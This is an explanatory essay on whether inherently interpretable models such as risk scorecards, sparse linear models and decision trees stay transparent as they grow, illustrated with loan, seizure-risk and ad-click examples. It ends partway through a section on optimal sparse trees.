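# Does architectural transparency survive scaling? The track record of inherently interpretable models

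## What makes a model transparent by design, and what does it mean to scale one?

An inherently interpretable model is a machine-learning model whose own structure is meant to serve as its explanation. The standard examples are small decision trees, short lists of rules and scoring formulas with a few terms. Such models are also called "ante-hoc", "self-interpretable" and "explainable by design", terms that *A Comprehensive Survey on Self-Interpretable Neural Networks* (Ji, Sun and colleagues, 2025) treats as synonyms. The main alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after the model is trained.

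Historically, most models that were transparent by design were simple and had few inputs, according to *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Gao, Meng and colleagues, 2026). Machine learning now also uses models with billions of parameters that work on free text and images. Whether these models can be transparent by design depends a good deal on what "transparent" means, which is easiest to define using a model small enough to read in full.

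### A loan model that fits on a card

Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *FasterRisk*, present an algorithm that learns risk scores from data. A risk score is a formula with few terms and whole-number points. One of their examples uses loan records from the credit-scoring company FICO to predict whether a borrower will default. It has seven conditions on five variables:

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
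| External risk estimate is 78 or lower | +2 |
| External risk estimate is 70 or lower | +2 |
| Credit accounts are on average 60 months old or less | +2 |
| At most 85% of accounts have never been delinquent | +2 |
| Months since the last credit inquiry: 0 or lower | +2 |
| Record of inquiries is missing (coded as −8 months) | −4 |
| Revolving debt is at most 37% of the credit limit | −2 |

The total converts to a risk of default:

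| Total points | Risk of default |
|---|---|
| −4 | 8.0% |
| −2 | 14.9% |
| 0 | 26.0% |
| 2 | 41.4% |
| 4 | 58.6% |
| 6 | 74.0% |
| 8 | 85.1% |
| 10 | 92.0% |

Suppose an applicant has an external estimate of 74, accounts that are four years old on average, 95% of them never delinquent, an inquiry five months ago and debt at 30% of the limit. The score is 2 + 2 − 2 = 2, which corresponds to a 41.4% risk of default. If the external estimate were 68, the score would be 4 and the risk 58.6%. The logistic function, $P = 1/(1+e^{-(s+w_0)/m})$, converts the score $s$ to a risk, using an offset $w_0$ and a scale $m$ set by the learning algorithm. On this card, every two points roughly double the odds of default. The point values are parameters, which are numbers learned from data during training.

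A reader can also find flaws in the card. A missing inquiry record is coded as −8, which satisfies both inquiry conditions for a net of −2 points, so missing information lowers the predicted risk. A lender may have a good reason to accept this, or may remove the line. The external risk estimate poses a different problem because it is a summary score produced elsewhere, and the card is no clearer than that input.

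Suppose the lender uses the same kind of formula with 50,000 variables, one for every merchant, payment type and month in an applicant's records. Every term is still visible and each step is still an addition, but working through a single applicant's score at one second per term would take almost fourteen hours. Any odd line about missing inquiries would be one among tens of thousands. Many of the variables also overlap, so the points assigned to any one of them depend on which others happened to get more weight in training.

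### Built in, or added afterwards

The computer scientist Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, describes an interpretable model as one with a constrained form, which makes it useful to someone or keeps it in line with known structure in the domain. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, write the idea as an optimisation problem:

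$$\min_{f \in \mathcal{A}} \; \big[\, E(f) + C\,H(f) \,\big]$$

Here $f$ is a candidate model, $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of models that meet the builder's constraints on form, $E(f)$ is the average error on the training examples, $H(f)$ is a penalty that rises as the model gets harder to read, and $C$ sets how much accuracy the builder would trade for readability. For the loan card, the constraints are a cap on the number of terms and whole-number points within a fixed range. Other domains need other constraints, and Rudin and colleagues doubt that a single best definition of interpretability exists. According to *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), it is still an open question which formal conditions make a model interpretable.

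A typical post-hoc method doesn't change the original model. It might fit a short linear formula to a complicated model's predictions for inputs close to one applicant's, then present the formula's weights as the reasons for the decision. Gao and colleagues count a method as intrinsic, rather than post-hoc, if its readable parts are part of the computation, so that changing them changes the output. The points on the loan card meet that test, but the fitted formula's weights do not, because changing them doesn't affect the original model's predictions.

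### Three senses of transparency

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, complained that papers called models interpretable without defining the term, and distinguished three senses of transparency. Simulatability means that a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters in reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive explanation. Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably reaches a unique solution, but Lipton saw no such guarantee for modern neural networks.

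Researchers still use these three senses to classify models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) applies them to current methods and limits the depth of decision trees to keep them simulatable. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019), a widely used taxonomy, nests the senses, so that every simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. This is stricter than Lipton's wording, which allows a model to be simulatable without being decomposable. If the variables on the loan card were labeled only A to E, anyone could still compute the risk by hand, but no part of the card would mean anything.

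Lipton's most quoted claim is that linear models, rule lists and decision trees are not intrinsically interpretable, and that a linear model with very many inputs or a deep tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A neural network computes its output in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the previous layer, adds a constant and applies a simple non-linear function. The weights and constants are the network's parameters. A network with five inputs, three units in the middle and one output has 22 parameters, so a person with a calculator can work through it in minutes, but nobody will do that for a model with 50,000.

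The comparison holds only for simulatability. The small network does badly on decomposability because nothing in it indicates what its three middle units stand for. Linear models can also fail on decomposability. In Lipton's example of a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age, infancy or weak immunity.

A model's size can be measured in more than one way. A decision tree asks a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a tree twenty levels deep can have more than a million leaves, yet each prediction takes at most twenty questions. Lipton therefore allowed for two kinds of simulatability, one for the whole model and one for the work behind a single output. Rudin makes a related point with the example of a lender that might refuse anyone who meets at least one of several hundred combinations of conditions, such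 as a recent delinquency together with a high share of delinquent trades. The full model fills pages, but a rejected applicant needs to see only one combination. An approval means that none of the combinations applied, so explaining it takes the whole list.

### Why linear models and trees are readable at all

Most writing on the subject takes the readability of simple models for granted. The philosopher Räz (2024), in *ML interpretability*, asks where it comes from, and finds that people grasp linear models and trees in different ways. A linear model has the form

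$$f(X) = \beta + w_1X_1 + w_2X_2 + \dots + w_nX_n$$

and the form does the work. Each input contributes separately, the contributions add up, and a given change in an input has the same effect everywhere. Someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them.

A tree offers no such inference. It cuts the space of possible inputs into regions $R_i$ and assigns each a constant prediction $c_i$:

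$$f(x) = \sum_i c_i \cdot I(x \in R_i)$$

where $I$ is 1 if the case falls in the region and 0 otherwise. Behaviour in one region is no guide to behaviour in the next. A reader has to start from the whole partition, and the tree diagram helps because it describes every region by a short series of splits.

Räz then names four things that make a model harder to read: more inputs, a larger model, more strongly curved effects of single variables, and more complex interactions, where the effect of one variable depends on the value of another. These factors do not form a single scale. A small tree can contain high-order interactions and stay readable, because each interaction is only a sequence of yes-or-no questions. It can also ignore most of a large set of inputs, as can a linear model with few non-zero weights. Deep neural networks are at the unreadable end on all four factors.

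Räz analyses the function a model computes but not how the model relates to the world, and so sets aside the instability in Lipton's flu example. That is reasonable for a philosopher, but a doctor or lender who reads a weight usually wants to learn something about patients or borrowers from it, so the model's relation to the world matters once it is in use.

### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

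Rudin's paper is the best-known argument for building transparency into models. She defines a black box as a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. She argues that people should stop adding explanations to black boxes used for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead.

Rudin's central argument concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches the computation that produced the output. A perfectly faithful explanation would equal the original model, making the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model on 90% of cases is wrong about the other 10%, and a user has no sure way to know which cases those are. An explanation can also closely match the model's predictions while using different variables. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict re-arrest. Journalists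 at ProPublica fitted a linear model to its outputs, found that race mattered in that model, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But race correlates with age and criminal history, so a model that uses only age and criminal history could produce the same pattern.

She adds practical objections. A judge who cannot see inside a model cannot tell whether it already accounts for the seriousness of the current charge. COMPAS does not account for it. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person, and if clerks mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all forms contain an error (about 73%, for 130 entries with independent errors).

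Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, agree that an explanation loses information, but they expect strict faithfulness to be unattainable. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, so that researchers can say when an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. They also argue that a claim of inherent interpretability needs the same testing as any post-hoc method. Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, observe that many supposedly interpretable designs later turned out to give unfaithful explanations.

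Rudin's position is strongest for tables of meaningful variables, where she disputes that readable models must be less accurate. She reports that she has not met a high-stakes application that requires a complete black box, and she would consider forbidding black boxes wherever an equally accurate interpretable model exists. She extends the argument to images with the example of a network that identifies birds by comparing parts of a photograph with typical parts from training pictures, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. The final sum is readable, but the layers that compute the similarities are those of an ordinary deep network, so much less of this model is interpretable than of a scorecard.

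### Three kinds of scaling

Models grow in at least three ways, and each puts pressure on a different part of transparency.

One measure of scale is the number of parameters. Rudin cites the psychological estimate that people can handle about seven items at once, give or take two, and the loan card is at that limit. A language model with seven billion parameters is small by current standards, but at four bits per parameter it still takes up 28 billion bits. Publishing them all gives a complete description that no one can read. Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* that no explanation of a system that performs well in a complex enough environment can be both short and completely faithful.

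Adding data affects model size differently in each family. A linear model gains weights only when the table gains columns, so adding rows, such as more borrowers, doesn't make it larger. A tree with no size limit keeps splitting as rows are added, and Räz notes that it can grow until it fits any finite dataset perfectly.

Harder tasks change what people can read in a model. Rudin and colleagues contrast tabular data, where each variable is meaningful on its own (age, number of past strokes), with raw data such as images and text, where a single pixel or word is of little use by itself. A short formula over a few pixels would not count as an interpretable image classifier. For raw data, they accept models that people can understand only in part.

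The dominant design for text is the transformer, the neural network behind today's large language models. It splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a list of numbers. Each layer updates every list with information from other tokens. A token's list at a given layer is called a hidden state. It may hold thousands of numbers, none of which has a label like "months since last inquiry".

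### Three checks

Because transparency has several senses and growth several directions, a claim that some family of models stays transparent at scale needs three separate checks.

One test of a scaled model is whether people can still read its form, either for the whole model or at least for the part behind one prediction. Lipton calls this simulatability. Counting terms, nodes or steps is usually enough to check it.

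In a transparent model, a weight, a tree split or a named unit should mean what a reader takes it to mean. The model's structure cannot guarantee this. Ji and colleagues warn that even when a network has a separate slot for each feature's contribution, the slots may hold spurious correlations or values that depend on interactions among features.

One test of a model's transparency is whether a person can use the model to predict, check or correct its output. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) propose judging interpretability research in general by the decisions it enables outside the field. Even at a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submitted papers drew criticism from at least one reviewer for not being actionable enough.

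Even if a model helps its users, its parts may not mean what they seem to mean. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works.

Correcting a model requires the most transparency, because a person must find the faulty part, change it and know what else will change. Removing the loan card's line about missing inquiry records adds four points for applicants without a record and does not change anyone else's score. Removing one weight out of 50,000 is equally simple arithmetic, but dozens of correlated variables may still carry the same information into the prediction.

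## Can a linear model still be read when it has thousands or billions of weights?

The usual way to keep a linear model readable when it has thousands of features is to train it so that most of its weights are exactly zero. The standard method is the lasso, which the statistician Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996. For $n$ examples with $p$ features each, it finds the weights $\beta$ that minimise

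$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - x_i \cdot \beta)^2 + \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |\beta_j|$$

The first sum is the squared error of the predictions. The second is a penalty on the size of every weight, with a strength $\lambda$ that the analyst sets. In the simplest case, where the features are uncorrelated and on a common scale, the lasso moves each ordinary least-squares weight towards zero by $\lambda/2$, and any weight smaller than that becomes exactly zero. With $\lambda = 0.4$, weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1 become 0.7, 0.1 and 0.

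A more direct approach would penalize the number of non-zero weights. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008) point out in *Stability Selection* that this quickly becomes infeasible to compute as the number of features grows, whereas the lasso remains practical with thousands.

### A seizure score with six lines

The direct approach works for small models. *Learning Optimized Risk Scores* (Ustun and Rudin, 2016) presents RiskSLIM, an algorithm that learns scoring systems like the loan card. It minimises prediction error plus a small penalty for each non-zero weight, and allows only whole-number points, typically from −5 to 5. It also reports how far the result could be from the best possible scoring system under the same constraints. On six public datasets with up to 113 features, Ustun and Rudin built five-line scoring systems in at most 20 minutes each. Two were provably optimal, but the remaining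 gap for a spam filter was 27.8%.

Optimising whole-number weights directly matters because rounding the weights of an ordinary model can ruin it. In a telemarketing example, plain rounding turned every weight into zero, so the model gave every customer the same risk.

The best-known RiskSLIM score is 2HELPS2B, which estimates whether a patient in intensive care will have a seizure in the next 24 hours. Ustun and Rudin's medical collaborators had 5,427 brain recordings (EEGs) from 41 hospitals, with 87 variables. The score uses six:

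| Finding | Points |
|---|---|
| Any EEG pattern with a frequency above 2 Hz | 1 |
| Epileptiform discharges | 1 |
| Any of three named periodic or rhythmic patterns | 1 |
| Patterns overlaid with fast or sharp activity | 1 |
| Earlier seizures | 1 |
| Brief rhythmic discharges | 2 |

A total of 0 means a seizure risk below 5%, a total of 3 means 50%, and 6 or more means above 95%. The score ranks a patient who will have a seizure above one who won't about 82% of the time. A logistic regression with 29 terms and no rounding does so 84% of the time.

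The card is short partly because a neurologist must first recognise these patterns in the recording, which takes extensive training. The score only adds up the results. Its inputs are still meaningful because they are standard clinical terms that a second neurologist can check.

Hospitals use the score. The University of Texas Medical Branch added it to its electronic records in January 2025, along with a recommended length of monitoring (Valaparla, Sharma and colleagues, 2025, *Optimization of continuous EEG monitoring in the inpatient setting*). Average monitoring time for low-risk patients fell by 22.5%, and all 18 patients who had seizures during monitoring had scored above the low-risk range. The study was small and only compared the months before and after the change. Doctors also followed the recommendation loosely. Patients with a score of 0 should have had one hour of monitoring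 but got 16.4 hours on average, down from 22.4 before the change. Valaparla and colleagues suggest that some doctors continued monitoring for other reasons, such as judging the chance of recovery after cardiac arrest.

Much of the 2026 work on such scores tries to make them shorter or easier to apply. Georgantas and Richiardi (2026), in *Gradient Boosted Risk Scores*, report 60% fewer rules on classification tasks than AutoScore, a regression-based method, at competitive accuracy. *Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) raises the concern that even adding +5 and −3 at the bedside invites mistakes under time pressure. *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit* (2026) keeps the small whole numbers but chooses them to maximise the benefit of decisions based on the score, rather than the score's accuracy.

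### A weight is not a feature's importance

A weight is the amount the output changes when one feature rises by one unit and all others stay the same. It does not measure how important the feature is, though people often read it that way. If a lender records the age of an account in years instead of months, an ordinary linear model's weight on it becomes twelve times larger, but the feature is no more important because every prediction stays the same.

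Putting all features on a common scale solves the problem of units, but not a deeper one that Haufe and colleagues described in 2014. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* sets out their example with two features. In its simplest form, the target $y$ is a signal $s$, the first feature is the signal plus noise $d$, and the second feature is the noise alone:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d, \qquad y = s$$

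The best prediction is therefore

$$\hat{y} = x_1 - x_2 = (s + d) - d = s$$

Suppose $x_1$ is the target $y$ plus independent noise, and $x_2$ is that noise alone. The linear model $y = x_1 - x_2$ then predicts perfectly, and the weight on $x_2$ is −1, as large in magnitude as the weight on $x_1$, even though $x_2$ is unrelated to the target. If the target and the noise have equal variance, a linear model with $x_1$ alone explains half the variance in $y$, a model with $x_2$ alone explains none, and a model with both explains all of it. Statisticians call $x_2$ a suppressor variable because it helps a prediction only by removing noise from another feature.

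*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model subtracts the part of blood pressure that age accounts for, so age gets a negative weight. A doctor might conclude from that weight that age protects against the disease. Someone auditing a hiring model could make a similar mistake about sex or race, since a large weight on one of these attributes may mean either that the model discriminates or that it removes the attribute's influence from other features.

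This problem doesn't depend on the model's size, since two weights are enough to produce it, and sparsity doesn't rule it out. Haufe and colleagues conclude that even a simple model can't be interpreted unambiguously without knowing how its data were generated. That is a strong objection to reading weights as facts about patients or applicants, but the −1 on $x_2$ still describes exactly how the model uses $x_2$ to compute its output.

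One remedy is to report each feature's covariance with the model's prediction instead of its weight. In the example, the covariance between $x_2$ and $\hat{y}$ is zero, so the noise feature drops out of the explanation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome*, a brain-imaging study from March 2026, converts its weights this way for connections among 400 brain regions. The converted values describe the data better than the weights do, but they are a poor guide to editing the model, because deleting $x_2$ for its zero covariance while keeping the same weight on $x_1$ would put all the noise back into the predictions.

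Another option is to forbid weights with misleading signs. *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression* (2025) introduces uniLasso, a variant of the lasso in which each weight must have the same sign as it would if its feature were the only one in the model. Its error is usually similar to the lasso's, and it often uses far fewer features. On health data from a large biobank, *Univariate-Guided Sparse Regression for Biobank-Scale High-Dimensional Omics Data* (2025) reports a model of heart disease with less than half as many features as the lasso's and almost the same test error. The method does badly when two features are positively correlated but their true weights have opposite signs. This is the case in the suppressor example, so the constraint reduces accuracy most where an ordinary model's signs would be most misleading.

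### Which of several similar features?

Large datasets often contain many versions of the same information, such as genes that act together or several measures of late payment. Once a lasso model includes one version, the others can explain little of the remaining error, so they tend to stay out. Faletto and Bien (2022) prove in *Cluster Stability Selection* that when two features measure the same hidden quantity equally well, with only a little noise in each, the lasso tends to select just one, and either is equally likely. A lender that retrained its model on next month's borrowers could therefore get nearly the same predictions but a different list of reasons for them.

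Nouraie, Zhu and Muller note in *A Stable Lasso* (2025) that if an irrelevant feature is highly correlated with relevant ones, the lasso may fail to tell them apart no matter how many examples it has.

Meinshausen and Bühlmann show how easily irrelevant features enter a model. They used data on the activity of 4,088 genes in 115 samples of a bacterium that produces vitamin B2. They shuffled the values of all but six genes across the samples, so that only those six could be related to vitamin production. They then set $\lambda$ by the usual method, cross-validation, which picks the value that predicts best on held-out samples. The resulting model included 14 of the shuffled genes.

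Their solution, stability selection, runs the lasso many times, each time on a random half of the samples. It keeps only the features that appear in a large share of the runs. If $\pi$ is the required share (above one half), $q$ the average number of features selected per run and $p$ the total number of features, the expected number $E(V)$ of irrelevant features in the final list has an upper bound:

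$$E(V) \le \frac{1}{2\pi - 1} \cdot \frac{q^2}{p}$$

With 4,088 genes, 20 selected per run and a required share of 90%, the bound is about 0.12, or roughly one false gene in eight such studies. The proof assumes that the lasso does at least as well as random guessing and that all irrelevant features are equally likely to be selected. Meinshausen and Bühlmann admit that the second assumption is stronger than one would like. In the vitamin data, at least four of the six real genes stood out clearly from the shuffled ones, and all six did when the penalties included extra randomness.

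Stability selection is much better at excluding irrelevant features than at keeping relevant ones. If ten features are near-copies of one another, each may appear in only a tenth of the runs, and a high threshold then excludes all ten. Faletto and Bien simulated such a case, with ten close copies of the strongest predictor, ten weaker predictors and 80 features of pure noise. Many of the weak predictors ranked above the copies of the strong one, and predictions were less accurate for most model sizes. Faletto and Bien propose counting how often any member of a group appears, then using a weighted average of the group as a single feature. An analyst must first know or estimate the groups, and the model's terms then represent groups rather than single measurements.

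Nouraie and colleagues change the penalty instead. They first rank the features by predictive value, taking correlations into account, and then multiply the penalty on the feature with rank $r$ by $1 - 1/r$. The top feature has no penalty, the second has half the usual penalty and the tenth has 90% of it. This made feature selection more stable in their tests, though a bad initial ranking would consistently favour the wrong feature.

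### Billions of weights at Google

Some linear models are too large for any of this to make them readable. *Ad Click Prediction* (McMahan, Holt and colleagues, 2013) describes the system Google then used to estimate how likely a user was to click on a search advertisement. It was a logistic regression, the same kind of formula as the loan card, but with billions of coefficients. Its features came from sources such as the search query and the words in the advertisement. The system also used the lasso's penalty, but to save memory when making predictions rather than to make the model readable.

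Reading a billion weights at one per second would take almost 32 years. But only a few hundred features are non-zero for any one advertisement and query. An engineer could list the terms for those features and add them up in minutes, so each prediction is still readable even though the whole model is not.

Whether the weights keep their meaning is more doubtful. Each one at least belongs to a named feature, because Google's engineers tested and rejected hashing, which saves memory by letting unrelated features share a weight. They couldn't go below several billion features without losing accuracy, and since the savings were small, they preferred to keep "interpretable (non-hashed) feature vectors". But in some of the models, half of all the features occurred only once in billions of training examples, which is far too little evidence to give a weight any meaning. The words in queries and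 advertisements also overlap heavily, so the weights on common features can have the same problems as the lasso's.

The engineers checked the system mostly from outside. They built a tool called GridViz that compared each version of the model's accuracy with a baseline for particular countries, query topics and page layouts. This helped them find problems that an overall average would hide, but the tool would work just as well on a black box. For corrections, they kept an index of thousands of input signals and the hundreds of models that used them. Because the inputs were named, they could trace a faulty signal and replace it. McMahan and colleagues describe no case in which someone found an error by reading the weights.

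### A short last step on a deep network

For images and free text, a deep network computes its own features, and its last layer is usually a linear model that combines them. In ResNet-50, a common image network, this layer weighs 2,048 features for each of 1,000 classes, so it has about two million weights.

Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, leave the rest of the network as it is and retrain only this layer. They use the elastic net, which combines the lasso's penalty with one on squared weights. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, 20 to 30 features per class were enough for nearly the original accuracy. Wong and colleagues also measured accuracy with only the ten largest weights per class, and with everything except those ten:

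| Last layer | All features | Ten largest weights only | All but the ten largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.0% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Sparse | 72.2% | 69.8% | 10.8% |

A list of the ordinary network's ten strongest features would be misleading, because the network performs almost as well without them as with them alone. The sparse version's performance depends almost entirely on its ten strongest features. People could also use these features, to some extent, to predict the model's choices. After seeing pictures of a class's features, online workers correctly identified which of three photographs the sparse model would favour 63% of the time, compared with 36% for the ordinary model and 33% by chance.

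The features have no names. Wong and colleagues had to use post-hoc methods to work out what each one responds to, either generating an image that activates it strongly or finding the image regions or words that matter most to it. The generated images were often hard to make out for standard networks, so the main examples come from networks trained to resist deliberately misleading changes to their inputs. Those networks were about 13 percentage points less accurate on ImageNet. Readers can see all the arithmetic in the last step, but understanding the features it adds up still depends on the kind of explanation that Rudin wanted to avoid.

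Even so, the method uncovered a real fault. Wong and colleagues examined a language model that its developers had retrained to stop treating mentions of identity groups as signs of a toxic comment. With a sparse last layer, identity words made up 43% of the words associated with its features for non-toxic comments. These post-hoc labels suggested that the retraining had reversed the bias instead of removing it. Wong and colleagues confirmed this with a direct test, adding the word "christianity" to comments that the model had correctly marked as toxic. In one case the score fell from 0.52 to 0.49, just enough to change the verdict.

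Newer designs shorten the last step further and adapt the network to it. *QPM* (2025) gives every class the same small number of features, typically five, and *MonoQPM* (2026) describes how this works. Every weight is either 0 or 1. An optimisation step assigns features to classes, and the network then trains further with those assignments fixed. This training pushes each feature towards something its classes have in common. In one example from *QPM*, the classes for Rottweilers and Greater Swiss Mountain Dogs share two features, so a reader can see at once which other features the model uses to tell the breeds apart. The reader still has to guess what those features detect by looking at where they respond in photographs.

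## Does a decision tree stay readable as it grows?

Each path through a decision tree ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction. Most learning algorithms build trees greedily. They pick the test that looks best for the whole dataset, then the one that looks best for each resulting group, and never revisit an earlier choice. CART (1984) and C4.5 (1993) are the best-known examples.

Suppose a lender has records of 12 past borrowers:

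| Borrowers | Late payment last year | High debt | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | yes | no | defaulted |
| 1 | yes | yes | defaulted |
| 2 | no | yes | defaulted |
| 6 | no | no | repaid |

The algorithm scores each possible first test by how mixed the resulting groups are. A common score is Gini impurity, which is $2p(1-p)$ for a group in which a share $p$ defaulted. It is 0.5 for an even mix and 0 if everyone in the group had the same outcome. Splitting on late payments gives a group of four who all defaulted and a group of eight of whom two did. Weighted by group size, the impurity is

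$$\tfrac{4}{12}\cdot 0 + \tfrac{8}{12}\cdot 2 \cdot 0.25 \cdot 0.75 = 0.25$$

Splitting on debt gives 0.33, so the algorithm tests late payments first. Among the remaining eight borrowers, the debt test separates the outcomes perfectly. The finished tree has two tests and three leaves: default for anyone with a late payment, default for anyone with high debt but no late payment, and repayment for everyone else.

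For a numeric feature such as income, the algorithm tries a threshold between each pair of neighbouring values. Van der Linden, Vos and colleagues note in *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (2024) that this makes learning a tree about as fast as sorting the data. But the resulting tree can, in theory, be arbitrarily larger than the smallest one that does the same job.

### One path or the whole tree

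A tree with $d$ levels of tests has at most $2^d$ leaves. A tree of depth 20 can therefore have over a million leaves, even though each decision takes at most 20 tests, while a tree of depth 6 can have only 64. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) limited ordinary trees to depth 6 in *A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* because deeper ones typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes (tests and leaves together).

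Trees learned from data are usually lopsided rather than full. In *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022) trained a 60-level tree on records of fatal road accidents. A full tree of that depth would have more than a billion billion leaves. Theirs had 9,969 nodes, which is still far too many to read.

A rejected applicant can follow one path through the tree to see why they were rejected, but a regulator who wants to know whether a higher income ever raises the predicted risk has to compare leaves from all over the tree. An engineer who changes the top test also has to look beyond one path, because the change may send any case down a different branch.

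Greedy growth seems to lengthen a tree's longest path more than its average one. Van der Linden and colleagues recount a 1995 experiment in which Murthy and Salzberg generated artificial data from known trees, then compared those trees with ones grown greedily from the data. The average path in the greedy trees was close to the ideal length, but the longest was about twice the ideal.

The number of leaves may matter more to readers than depth. *Near-Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (Babbar, McTavish and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 study in which people rated trees with fewer leaves as more interpretable. Among trees with the same number of leaves, they preferred deep ones to shallow ones.

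### Why trees keep growing

More training data usually makes a greedily grown decision tree larger. In *The Effects of Training Set Size on Decision Tree Complexity*, Oates and Jensen (1997) tested five pruning methods on 19 datasets and found that tree size often rose in proportion to the number of training examples, even when accuracy did not improve significantly. Discarding examples at random often gave a much smaller tree that was just as accurate.

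Noise explains much of this growth. Suppose 10% of borrowers default for reasons that the lender's records don't capture. That is about 100 cases among 1,000 borrowers and about 10,000 among 100,000. An algorithm that splits until every leaf is pure has to separate these cases from their neighbours, so the tree grows with the data even though there is nothing new to learn.

Pruning is meant to limit a tree's growth by removing branches that contribute too little. The algorithm can test branches on held-out data or add a penalty for each leaf. If the penalty for a leaf equals three errors, a branch that adds four leaves has to correct more than 12 errors to be kept. But the trees that Oates and Jensen studied grew despite pruning. One likely reason is that the algorithm chose each split because it fitted the training data, so some branches look useful by chance, and a larger dataset leaves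 room for more of them. An analyst can always prune further to reach a readable size, but this usually reduces accuracy.

Van der Linden and colleagues found a similar pattern with modern methods. With more data, greedy trees without a depth limit matched or exceeded the accuracy of the best small trees, but they were always much larger.

### Tests that a decision did not need

Even a short path can mislead. The lender's tree predicts default for everyone with high debt, whatever their payment record. But a borrower with high debt and no late payments reaches "default" through two tests, first of payment record and then of debt. If they read both tests as reasons, they might think that a clean record had counted against them.

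The simplest example in *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020) has the same structure. In the paper, a path is redundant if some of the features it tests could take any value without changing the prediction. The number of redundant tests on a path can grow without limit. If a model should answer "yes" whenever at least one of $m$ conditions holds, any exact tree has a path with $m$ tests where one would be enough. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because a tree has to test the conditions in some order.

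Redundancy is also common in practice. In a 2022 study, Izza and colleagues used two programs to train trees on dozens of public datasets. On average, 32.1% of paths were redundant in trees from Interpretable AI, a commercial tool, and 46.9% in trees from an older program called ITI. The Interpretable AI trees were limited to six levels, and a higher limit would in most cases have increased the share of redundant paths. Even in published trees from algorithms that look for the smallest accurate tree, 55% to 75% of paths were redundant. One of these trees has only eight leaves, but its longest path tests five features where two are enough.

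A simple program can remove the unnecessary features from a path. It lets each feature in turn take any value and checks whether the case could then reach a leaf with a different prediction. If not, it drops the feature. This took an average of 0.06 seconds per tree for the Interpretable AI trees and 0.29 seconds for the ITI trees. The shortened explanation is exact, unlike most post-hoc explanations, but it is not always unique. On a dataset of insurance customers, one path with ten tests had 39 different minimal explanations, each with two to four features, so someone still has to choose which one to show the customer.

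Izza and colleagues conclude that trees should not count as interpretable if interpretability means short explanations, which seems too strong. A path with redundant tests is still an accurate record of what the tree did, and a program can shorten it in a fraction of a second. Their result does show that the tests on a path are not the same as the reasons for a decision, in small trees as well as large ones.

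### How forests gave up the readable tree

Greedy trees are unstable, because changing a few training examples can change the top test and, with it, everything below. Random forests, which the statistician Leo Breiman introduced in 2001, exploit this instability by training each tree on a random resample of the data and considering only a few randomly chosen features at each split. Combining the trees' votes then cancels out many of their individual errors. Boosting, the other main way to combine trees, builds them one after another and fits each to the errors left by the earlier ones.

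Such a collection of models is called an ensemble. One with 500 trees of 64 leaves each has 32,000 leaves and 31,500 tests. If each tree is six levels deep, a reader tracing a single prediction has to follow 3,000 tests, which takes 50 minutes at one second per test. So an ensemble loses the short path that keeps even a large single tree partly readable. In boosting, a reader also can't interpret a leaf on its own, because it might hold a correction of −0.03 to a running total across all 500 trees.

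In a 2001 essay, "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures", Breiman, who had also co-invented CART, gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. He gave forests an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability. He preferred forests, arguing that the goal was accurate information and that analysts could extract it from a complex model afterwards. Izza and colleagues trace trees' reputation for interpretability back at least to this essay.

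### Searching for the best small tree

Researchers who disagree with Breiman's choice have tried to find better small trees. GOSDT, short for Generalized and Scalable Optimal Sparse Decision Trees, is an algorithm from 2020 that finds the tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training errors} + \lambda \times \text{number of leaves}$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, an extra leaf improves the objective only if it corrects more than 1% of the training examples. The penalty also limits the tree's size. With two possible outcomes, a tree with a single leaf is wrong at most half the time, so its objective is at most 0.51. A tree with 52 leaves has an objective of at least 0.52, so the best tree can't have more than 51 leaves, however many rows the dataset has.

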